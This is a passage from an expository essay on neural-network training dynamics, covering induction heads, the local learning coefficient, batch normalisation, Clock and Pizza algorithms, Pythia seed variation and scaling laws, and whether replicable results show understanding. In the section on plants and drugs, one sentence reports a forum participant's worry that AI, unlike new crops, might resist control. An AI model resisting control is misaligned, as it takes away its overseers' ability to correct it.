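The models penalised throughout training never showed the sudden improvement in grammar, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. That is a little too strong, because these models still scored above the 0.5 that guessing would give on BLiMP, so they learned a fair amount, and the team accepts that they eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. Besides stopping heads from specialising, the penalty discouraged every head from attending to grammatically linked words, which are often the most useful ones, so the models may have done worse partly because they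 had less information. Still, this is much better evidence than removing heads at the end, because the penalised models had all of training to learn another solution.

The effect of lifting the penalty depended on when the researchers did it. Penalised models began to adopt another strategy after about 6,000 updates. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, the grammatical heads formed even sooner and more strongly than usual. If they waited much longer, the sudden growth of these heads never happened. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the switch produced the worst models. The two strategies therefore seem to compete, and whichever is established first can keep the other from developing, which nobody could have learned from a final checkpoint.

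The last row of the table suggests that a brief penalty also improves the model, but this result is less certain. Chen and colleagues tried several lengths and chose 3,000 updates because it gave the lowest loss, which favours the brief penalty in the comparison. Its advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

### The local learning coefficient

Olsson's and Chen's teams knew which ability they wanted to explain. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues wanted to find stages of training without choosing an ability first. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), they tracked the local learning coefficient, a quantity from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work on statistical models.

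Around a good set of parameters there is a region where the loss is almost as low. The region shrinks as one tolerates less extra loss, and the coefficient measures how fast it does so. If V(ε) is the volume of the region where the loss is at most ε above its minimum, then for very small ε

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

In this formula λ is the local learning coefficient (not the λ in Chen's penalty), c is a constant, and m is a whole number. In the examples below m is 1, so the logarithm drops out.

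Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The loss stays within ε for any w between −√ε and √ε, a region of width 2ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^¼ and λ is ¼. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the first region ten times narrower but the second only about three times narrower. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

The coefficient λ is therefore a bit like half the number of parameters that matter. The model a × b × x has two parameters, but when ab = 1, raising a and lowering b to keep their product at 1 doesn't change any output, so λ is ½ instead of 1. The steepness of the loss doesn't affect λ, so 100w² has the same λ as w² despite being a hundred times as sharp.

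Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated it. From each checkpoint, a program takes many small random steps that tend towards low loss and stay close to it. If the loss rises very little on average, many changes to the parameters must be harmless, and λ is low. λ is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached, but the researchers found that the estimates were stable.

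Their first model was a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. The estimated λ rose and fell during training, with brief plateaus in between, and they used the plateaus to divide training into five stages. Then they looked for changes within each stage.

| Updates | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learned which token usually follows the current one |
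| 900–6,500 | Learned common phrases and began using word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The table shows that the heads that would later form the induction circuit began passing information to one another during the second stage, before there was any visible effect on attention or on the model's answers. The sudden improvement therefore followed a gradual build-up.

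The second model had about 50,000 parameters and learned to work out a numerical rule from examples in its input. It also went through five stages. Between 40,000 and 320,000 updates, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at handling unusually large ones. Over the same period, many parameters in its last layers went to zero and the estimated λ fell sharply. In this model too, the researchers found no significant change in the last stage.

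These results show that changes in λ and changes in the network tend to come together, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of cause to later work. Watanabe's theory does suggest why a change might come at a particular time. In Bayesian statistics, which weighs all possible parameter settings at once, the preferred region is approximately the one where this quantity is lowest:

n × loss + λ log n

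where n is the number of training examples. Say region 1 has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and region 2 has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 30. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 169 and 297, so the simpler region 1 wins. With 100,000 they are about 10,115 and 9,345, so region 2 wins. The preference switches at around 20,000 examples, though nothing special happens in the data at that point.

This explanation describes a process that weighs all possible sets of parameters, whereas ordinary training adjusts a single set to reduce the loss. Hoogland and colleagues say the general connection between the two processes is not yet understood. No existing theory explains the stages in which λ fell.

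### Sudden changes inside a smooth curve

In 2025, researchers looked for stages in finer detail. Hoogland and colleagues report that a follow-up study estimated λ separately for different parts of a network and for different kinds of data. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes where the loss curve is smooth. Such changes can occur there because many sudden drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve, as with the separate patterns that deep linear networks learn.

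Their method, POLCA, extends the accounting that Lan and colleagues did for individual parameters. It assigns shares of the loss change to directions, which are combinations of many parameters, and does so for each training or test example separately. Leaving aside a small correction for curvature, the share for example x and direction b is

(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

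Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curved most at various checkpoints. They then grouped examples whose shares had changed similarly over the run.

In one test, a model with nine million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers. The researchers checked whether grouping the answer's digits would separate out those that involved carrying, as when 7 + 5 puts an extra 1 in the next column. Groups based on ordinary loss curves mainly reflected the digits' positions, and only 51% of cases in the group with the most carries involved one. That share rose to 79% with Lan and colleagues' accounting and to 97% with POLCA. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions the researchers examined had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One of these groups consisted of places where the model had to predict "to" or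 "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The groups are probably real, since the carrying skill was known in advance and the method recovered it. It is less clear that the changes should be called "breakthroughs". Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's slope changes most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. They count it as hidden if it comes, on average across the group, after the ordinary loss has levelled off. Each curve also shows only a share of the loss. That share can drop suddenly while the shares for other directions rise to offset it, in which case the model does not suddenly get better at anything.

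### Whether stages depend on the measure

Rylan Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that many sudden improvements come from the way people score a model. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all of them are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, so the score can seem to jump even though the model has been improving all along.

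This objection doesn't affect the main results on induction heads, because in those results in-context learning is measured as the difference between two losses, with no pass mark. Chen and colleagues checked their results with continuous measures and still found sudden changes. The changes also remained when they plotted progress against the overall size of the parameters instead of the number of updates.

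A different choice of measure can still move or remove a boundary. In their second model, Hoogland and colleagues found clear boundaries with λ but not with the usual statistics of the loss's curvature. They also looked for plateaus on a logarithmic time scale, where the same change per update looks a hundred times as steep at update 100,000 as at update 1,000. An ordinary scale might give different boundaries late in training. The boundaries are best seen as a useful way to divide up a run. Independent measures changed between them and other seeds gave similar divisions, which is evidence that they mean something.

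Checkpoint spacing matters just as much. Most of Pythia's checkpoints are roughly 2.1 billion tokens apart. If its models formed induction heads between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as Olsson's did, only one checkpoint would fall inside that period, and a gradual change could look like a jump. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured their adding model every 20 updates, but they expect that large models will have fewer checkpoints and that the results will be weaker. Researchers could at least recompute the missing checkpoints for a run that can be replayed exactly, such as OPEN-1B.

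Researchers also risk fitting an explanation to the results afterwards, because with enough measures they will find something that changes in almost any period. Hoogland and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the stage boundaries with λ and by reporting the stages in which they found nothing. But they still chose what to look for within each stage, and they say they may have missed other developments.

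### Why a stage comes when it does

The best evidence about timing comes from experiments that changed when a stage occurred. Olsson and colleagues made in-context learning appear earlier by making induction heads easier to form, and Chen and colleagues made the grammatical heads appear earlier by briefly suppressing them. Nanda and colleagues delayed grokking by reducing weight decay. These experiments identify factors that affect when a structure forms, but they don't explain why an unaltered model forms it after, say, three billion tokens rather than ten billion. The equation for deep linear networks does give the time, but only for networks that can learn nothing more than weighted sums.

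Olsson and colleagues came closest to predicting a stage. Their hypothesis implied that one-layer models with blended keys would acquire in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and the models with blended keys did acquire it. They predicted whether the stage would occur, but not when. Chen's and Hoogland's teams found their stages by examining completed runs. Someone who trains another transformer like Olsson's can reasonably expect the improvement between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but only because it happened then in the earlier models.

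## Whether replicable results show understanding

Someone who expects the next transformer to start learning from context at the same point in training as Olsson's did is relying on repetition rather than an explanation. People sometimes also treat repetition as a sign of understanding, arguing that developers must understand chatbots because they can train working ones repeatedly. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on what the developers have repeated.

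### Three ways to repeat a result

Gensyn's OPEN-1B allows a replay, which repeats one training run exactly. A successful replay shows that the record is complete, but it would succeed whatever the training had produced. If the original run went wrong by bad luck, the replay will go wrong in the same way.

Retraining a model with the same setup but a different random seed shows which results survive different random choices. Whether a result replicates depends on what one compares. For example, the model a × b × x can end training with both parameters at 1, or with one near 2.06 and the other near 0.49, depending on where it starts. Either way it returns its input unchanged, so the result replicates perfectly if one compares the models' outputs, but not at all if one compares their parameters.

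Researchers can also independently confirm a finding about training, usually on other models. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Tigges and others (2024, cited in *PolyPythias* by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) saw induction heads and several other circuits appear in the Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens.

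In *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024), Herrmann, Lange and colleagues use "computational reproducibility" to mean getting the same output from the same computation and "replicability" to mean reaching the same scientific conclusion. They say that reproducibility may be necessary for replicability but is not sufficient. The Pythia result supports Olsson's finding without a repeat of her team's runs, which suggests that reproducibility isn't always necessary.

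### From making to understanding

The argument from repetition goes like this:

1. A training recipe reliably produces a certain behaviour.
2. Nobody can reliably produce a behaviour without grasping what matters for it.
3. So the people who use the recipe understand the behaviour.

Lillicrap and Kording come close to saying that replicable results show understanding. They write that training recipes "offer replicable means of producing working systems", and that the recipes also give the kind of understanding that helps people intervene and predict. But they present this understanding as something recipes offer in addition to replicability, not as a result of it, and they deny that anyone grasps how the finished network works. They value the recipe because people can alter it, whereas someone who had only a working network's architecture and parameters could do little beyond the task the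 network already performs.

It seems right to make the weaker claim that people have a pragmatic understanding of a recipe if they can change it and roughly predict how the model will change. But they don't get that understanding by following the recipe unchanged. A baker who has made the same loaf a hundred times may not know what would happen with half the yeast, but could find out by trying it, even without knowing any biology.

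The argument's main weakness is the phrase "what matters" in the second premise. Producing a result reliably requires that somebody has found a set of ingredients that works, but it may not require knowing which of them are needed, or why.

### Plants and drugs

In a comment on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compared trained networks with other things people make. He thought an engineer can usually work out why a bridge, a plane or the Linux operating system does something odd, but that this is much harder for plant cultivars (varieties that people have bred), most drugs and trained networks. But he worried that telling the public "we have no idea" how such things work would be a little misleading.

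Growers and drug companies can make the same product for decades without being able to answer many questions about why it works as it does. This is a problem for the second premise, though some of their reliability comes from copying. A nursery that grows roses from cuttings copies a finished plant, much as a company copies a file of parameters, and it doesn't need to know how the rose was bred. Retraining a network is more like crossing the same two parents again. A breeder who does this at least knows which parents to use, but may not know why their offspring resist mildew.

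Another commenter pointed out that the public had been wary of genetically engineered plants because nobody understood their internal details. People were partly reassured because humans had bred plants for thousands of years, which ruled out many dangers. (Byrnes replied that he had meant ordinary breeding, which never caused much alarm.) A long record can therefore justify confidence without an explanation, but only for conditions like those in the record. One participant doubted that AI would stay within such conditions, contrasting it with drugs, which endanger only the people who take them, and new crops, which won't resist control in unfamiliar ways.

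### A technique that outlived its explanation

Batch normalisation is a better test because Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, offered an explanation along with the technique. For each internal value in a layer, the program subtracts the mean across the batch and divides by the standard deviation. Values of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do 102, 104 and 106. The program then usually rescales and shifts the results with learned parameters. Networks with this step train faster and tolerate larger learning rates.

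Each layer of a network gets its input from the layers before it, so every update to the earlier layers changes what the later ones receive, and the later layers have to keep adjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change in inputs internal covariate shift and thought that batch normalisation helped by reducing it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, using a standard image classifier and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained one version without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added immediately after it. The noise shifted the mean and changed the spread of the values by different amounts at every update, making the layers' inputs even less stable than in the plain network. If stable inputs were the reason batch normalisation helped, the noise should have removed the improvement.

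The noisy network trained nearly as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and both did much better than the plain network. Adding the same noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader measure of the shift, in case the mean and spread were the wrong things to look at. They calculated how much a layer's gradient changed when they updated the layers before it. This shift was often larger in networks with batch normalisation. A 25-layer linear network learned far better with batch normalisation, even though its gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated, whereas they hardly differed without it.

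Santurkar and colleagues think batch normalisation works by making the loss smoother, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance and training can take bigger steps. They compared networks with and without batch normalisation and found a nearly hundredfold difference, early in training, in how well one gradient predicted the next ones along its direction. Some other normalisation methods shifted the layers' inputs more than no normalisation did, but still smoothed the loss and improved training. This result is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, that batch normalisation helps by reducing those shifts.

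The noise experiment is stronger evidence against the old explanation than the measurements are for the new one, because a smoother loss could accompany faster training without being the whole cause. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts that there is strong evidence against the covariate shift explanation but gives a different account, in which normalising separates the length of a set of parameters from its direction so that training can adjust each independently. Both accounts may be partly right.

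By 2018, batch normalisation had more than 6,000 citations and was a default part of most deep networks. People had used it successfully for three years while the most widely accepted explanation was probably wrong. They knew useful things, such as where to put the normalisation step and that it allowed a higher learning rate. But someone who believed the explanation would have expected the noisy network to fail and had little reason to try a method that made the inputs less stable.

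### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In his speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, and he used batch normalisation as an example. He granted that alchemy had worked for some things, such as metallurgy and glassmaking. But alchemists also believed they could turn other metals into gold, and Rahimi wanted systems used in healthcare and public debate to rest on firmer knowledge.

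Yann LeCun replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has usually come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for years because the theory was lacking, even though the networks worked.

LeCun's history is broadly right, but it counts against the argument that replicable results show understanding. If engineers could build dependable steam engines without thermodynamics, then people can make something reliably without knowing why it works. Rahimi and LeCun agreed on this, but disagreed about how long a field should go without that knowledge and how much effort it should spend on getting it.

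An experiment like the one with the noisy network can make modest progress by ruling out an explanation, even when no one has a full theory. But researchers may not get much credit for it. Herrmann and colleagues endorse Nakkiran and Belkin's complaint that the main machine-learning conferences undervalue experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application.

### The same answers from different algorithms

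The argument from repetition has a further problem when applied to the behaviour of finished networks, because two networks can behave identically for different reasons. Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm in five networks trained with different seeds to add with remainders, but similar networks can learn a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Some networks had normal attention, while others had constant attention, which they couldn't use to multiply. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy, but those with constant attention tended to use a different method, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza algorithm.

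Both methods place the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles, while the Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a circle with five numbers, the point halfway between 3 (at 216°) and 4 (at 288°) lies at 252°, 0.81 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling that angle gives 504°, which is the same as 144°, the position of the right answer, 2.

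The weakness of this method is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their halfway point near the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 12 and 6 meet exactly in the middle, and so do 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 6 o'clock and the second to 8 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm therefore gives a weaker score to the right answer when the inputs are far apart:

score for c = |cos(half the angle between a and b)| × clock score for c

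On the five-number circle, the right answer scores 0.81 for 3 and 4 but only 0.31 for 0 and 3. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases.

Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in a typical network with constant attention. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8% with a single circle and was 91.4% with three. A typical network with normal attention reached 100% with only three circles.

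They then trained networks with varying mixtures of normal and constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly normal attention tended to use the Clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the switch to the Clock algorithm required a higher proportion of normal attention. Someone watching only the final accuracy would not have noticed the change in algorithm.

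Many of the networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in clear circles, and in networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues left the other methods for later research.

The two typical networks did come from different recipes, since their attention differed, and a defender of the argument could point this out. But Zhong and colleagues report that the starting parameters can also affect which algorithm a network learns. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) found more variation in 30 small networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The researchers looked for the smallest group of units that carried the running answer by replacing the units' values with values from another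 input and checking whether the network's answer changed to match. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

The same algorithm can use different numbers of units, because a network can store the same information in one place or spread it over several. The clock and Pizza algorithms may also be more similar than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both are versions of a method based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives a way to identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly favours a set of evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer is in nearly every set. In one Pizza network, for example, some neurons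 responded to numbers about four apart.

The mechanism did replicate at this level of description, but the description leaves out how each network gets from its two inputs to a set of favoured answers, which is where the clock and the Pizza differ. Even the explanation of the Pizza algorithm was incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling step by trying every input, but did not explain how the neurons carried it out.

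Networks trained on physical data show a similar mix of agreement and difference. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds them together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Large changes to the architecture or settings could lead to different algorithms. But within the range the study explored, the networks that did well on new nuclei shared several features, including that they arranged the proton and neutron numbers along a spiral. Stretching the spiral changed the predicted energies much as one term in a standard physics formula does.

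### Fifty runs of a language model

Retraining a language model many times is expensive, so researchers have usually had to draw conclusions from one run. Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs to the Pythia collection, bringing it to ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the starting parameters and the contents of the batches.

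On the whole, the recipe was reliable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy, went through similar phases at similar times and represented grammatical information in similar ways. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the models' individual answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. From about 10,000 updates until the end of training, kappa was around 0.5. For example, if two models would agree on 30% of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 65%. This fits what Summers and Dinneen saw in image classifiers, whose overall accuracy was much more stable than their answers for individual images.

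The models agreed more at about 1,000 updates, with a kappa of roughly 0.7, when they knew much less. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were then giving the same wrong default answers. So a result can replicate well because the models have not yet learned enough to differ.

In two of the fifty runs, both of the largest size (seeds 3 and 4), the loss jumped during training and accuracy dropped. The researchers summarised each checkpoint with statistics of its parameters and grouped the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order. The two unstable runs left the usual path well before their test scores fell, and later returned to an earlier state.

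This is a useful description of what happened to the parameters, but it doesn't explain why these seeds failed and the other eight did not. Stein and Raidl would count this as learning opacity. An exact replay of seed 3 would reproduce the jump in the loss without explaining it. The states also gave little early warning, because reliable predictions of a model's final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates. With only ten runs of that size, two of them far from the rest, even a close statistical fit is fairly weak evidence.

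Studies of the models' internal structure also find that broad features recur more reliably than details. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, and reports an "astonishing degree of universality" in the model's large-scale organisation. It also reports differences between seeds that its researchers did not trace to a source. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Tigges and others' study of Pythia found that the overall algorithm for a task stayed the same through training and usually across model sizes, but the individual components carrying it out could change.

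### Scaling laws

The cases so far make it tempting to conclude that repeated success shows nothing about understanding. Scaling laws are the hardest case for that view. Within a family of models, the loss on new text falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data or computation. For parameters, one can write the curve as

loss ≈ floor + A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters, the floor is a loss that increasing N can't get below, A is a coefficient, and α is the exponent that determines how quickly the loss falls as N grows. Halving the gap between the loss and the floor takes a model eight times as large if α is ⅓, and about a thousand times as large if α is 0.1.

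*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that such curves hold over many orders of magnitude for both language and images. Developers can therefore fit a curve to small models and forecast the loss of a large one before training it. This goes beyond repeating a recipe, because the forecast is numerical and concerns a model that nobody has trained yet. In Lenhard's sense, the developers have a pragmatic understanding of how the loss depends on size. But people can forecast something without being able to explain it, as harbour pilots did with tide tables long before Newton explained the tides. People still disagree about why the loss follows such a curve and what determines α.

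The most popular explanation is that the data already contain power laws. In ordinary text, the hundredth most common word appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Suppose a model learns separate pieces of knowledge in order of how often they are needed, and the kth piece is needed in proportion to 1/k². After the model has learned n pieces, the loss from the rest is roughly 1/n, so learning twice as many pieces halves it. On this account, the exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies fall in the data. If they fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^1.5, the remaining loss is about 2/√n, and the model has to learn four times as many pieces to halve it.

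Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, say that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on real text. They offer a formula for the case where the amount of data is the limit. It uses two measurements of the text: how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context. The formula has no adjustable numbers, and they report a remarkably good match with models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. If this holds up for larger models and other text, it will be the kind of explanation theorists have wanted.

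A rival view attributes the exponents to the network. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that they are fixed, and that changes to the data or architectural details affect only coefficients such as A. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) suggests a mechanism based on softmax, the calculation attention uses to turn tokens' scores into weights that add up to 1. To give one token nearly all the weight, the network must make the differences between scores very large. The paper reports that the loss then falls as a power law with an exponent of ⅓, while the scores grow with the same exponent. It describes the agreement with published results from Pythia, OLMo and other models as preliminary.

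Simon and colleagues list several more candidate explanations, including the dimension of the data and the way networks pack many features into few neurons. Not all of the theories compete directly, because some concern limits on data and others concern limits on model size. Where they cover the same case, an experiment could distinguish them. Training one architecture on texts with very different statistics should change the exponent if it comes from the data, but not if it is universal.

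As of September 2026, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law* still described the origins of scaling laws as debated, and noted that this makes future scaling harder to predict and improve. A developer who wants the loss to fall faster would like to know whether better text can change the exponent or only the coefficient. The curve for existing models doesn't show this, or the size at which the pattern will break down.

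### Whether understanding requires replication

Replication might be necessary for understanding, even if it isn't enough. Herrmann and colleagues quote Karl Popper's remark that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", and think that an unknown share of machine-learning research fits this description. In 2018, one team found that properly set up LSTMs, an older type of language network, outperformed newer designs. A 2019 review of medical prediction studies found no advantage for machine learning over logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In a comparison of methods for predicting survival, almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on which datasets and measures the researchers chose.

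The strongest reason to replicate a result before trying to understand it is that the result may not be true. The newer language networks, for example, were not better, so any explanation of why they were would have been wrong. Herrmann and colleagues want more studies that compare existing methods or repeat earlier work, done by people who don't favour any of the methods. They also want more openly exploratory research aimed at insight, since they think most experimental papers present exploratory work as if it tested a hypothesis. A successful replication may bring no new insight, as they acknowledge, but it adds evidence that there is something to explain.

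How much replication an explanation needs depends on what it is about. Nanda and colleagues' claim that their main network used five frequencies is about one set of parameters. Others can check it by removing the same frequencies from the same network, and it would remain true even if no other network used the clock algorithm. A claim about what training tends to produce needs evidence from many runs. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) criticizes researchers for usually studying a circuit in a single model, often at a single checkpoint, without knowing whether it exists in a model trained with another seed.

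People need to be even more careful if they want to use a network to learn about the world. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit in the model might seem to show how the disease works, but retraining with a different seed might produce a different circuit. Finding the same circuit in every retrained model would be better evidence that the disease works that way, though all the models could have learned the same coincidental pattern in the data.

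The method for finding a circuit also has to give the same result each time it is run. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common method can return quite different circuits from run to run, even with the same data. Its own method keeps a component only if the search selects it often enough over many random trials. In 40 repetitions on 100 kinds of image, two circuits for the same kind shared, on average, about 97% of their combined components. This removes one source of doubt, but the agreement can't show that the circuits are correct, because the method keeps only stable components by design and could find the same wrong circuit every time.

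People can therefore reproduce a result without knowing why it occurs, or understand why it occurs without being able to reproduce it. Training another network to add doesn't require knowing the clock algorithm, and someone who understands the algorithm perfectly may have no computer to train a network on. An engineer who got one of the two bad Pythia runs could probably get a good one by starting again with a different seed, and still not know what had gone wrong.
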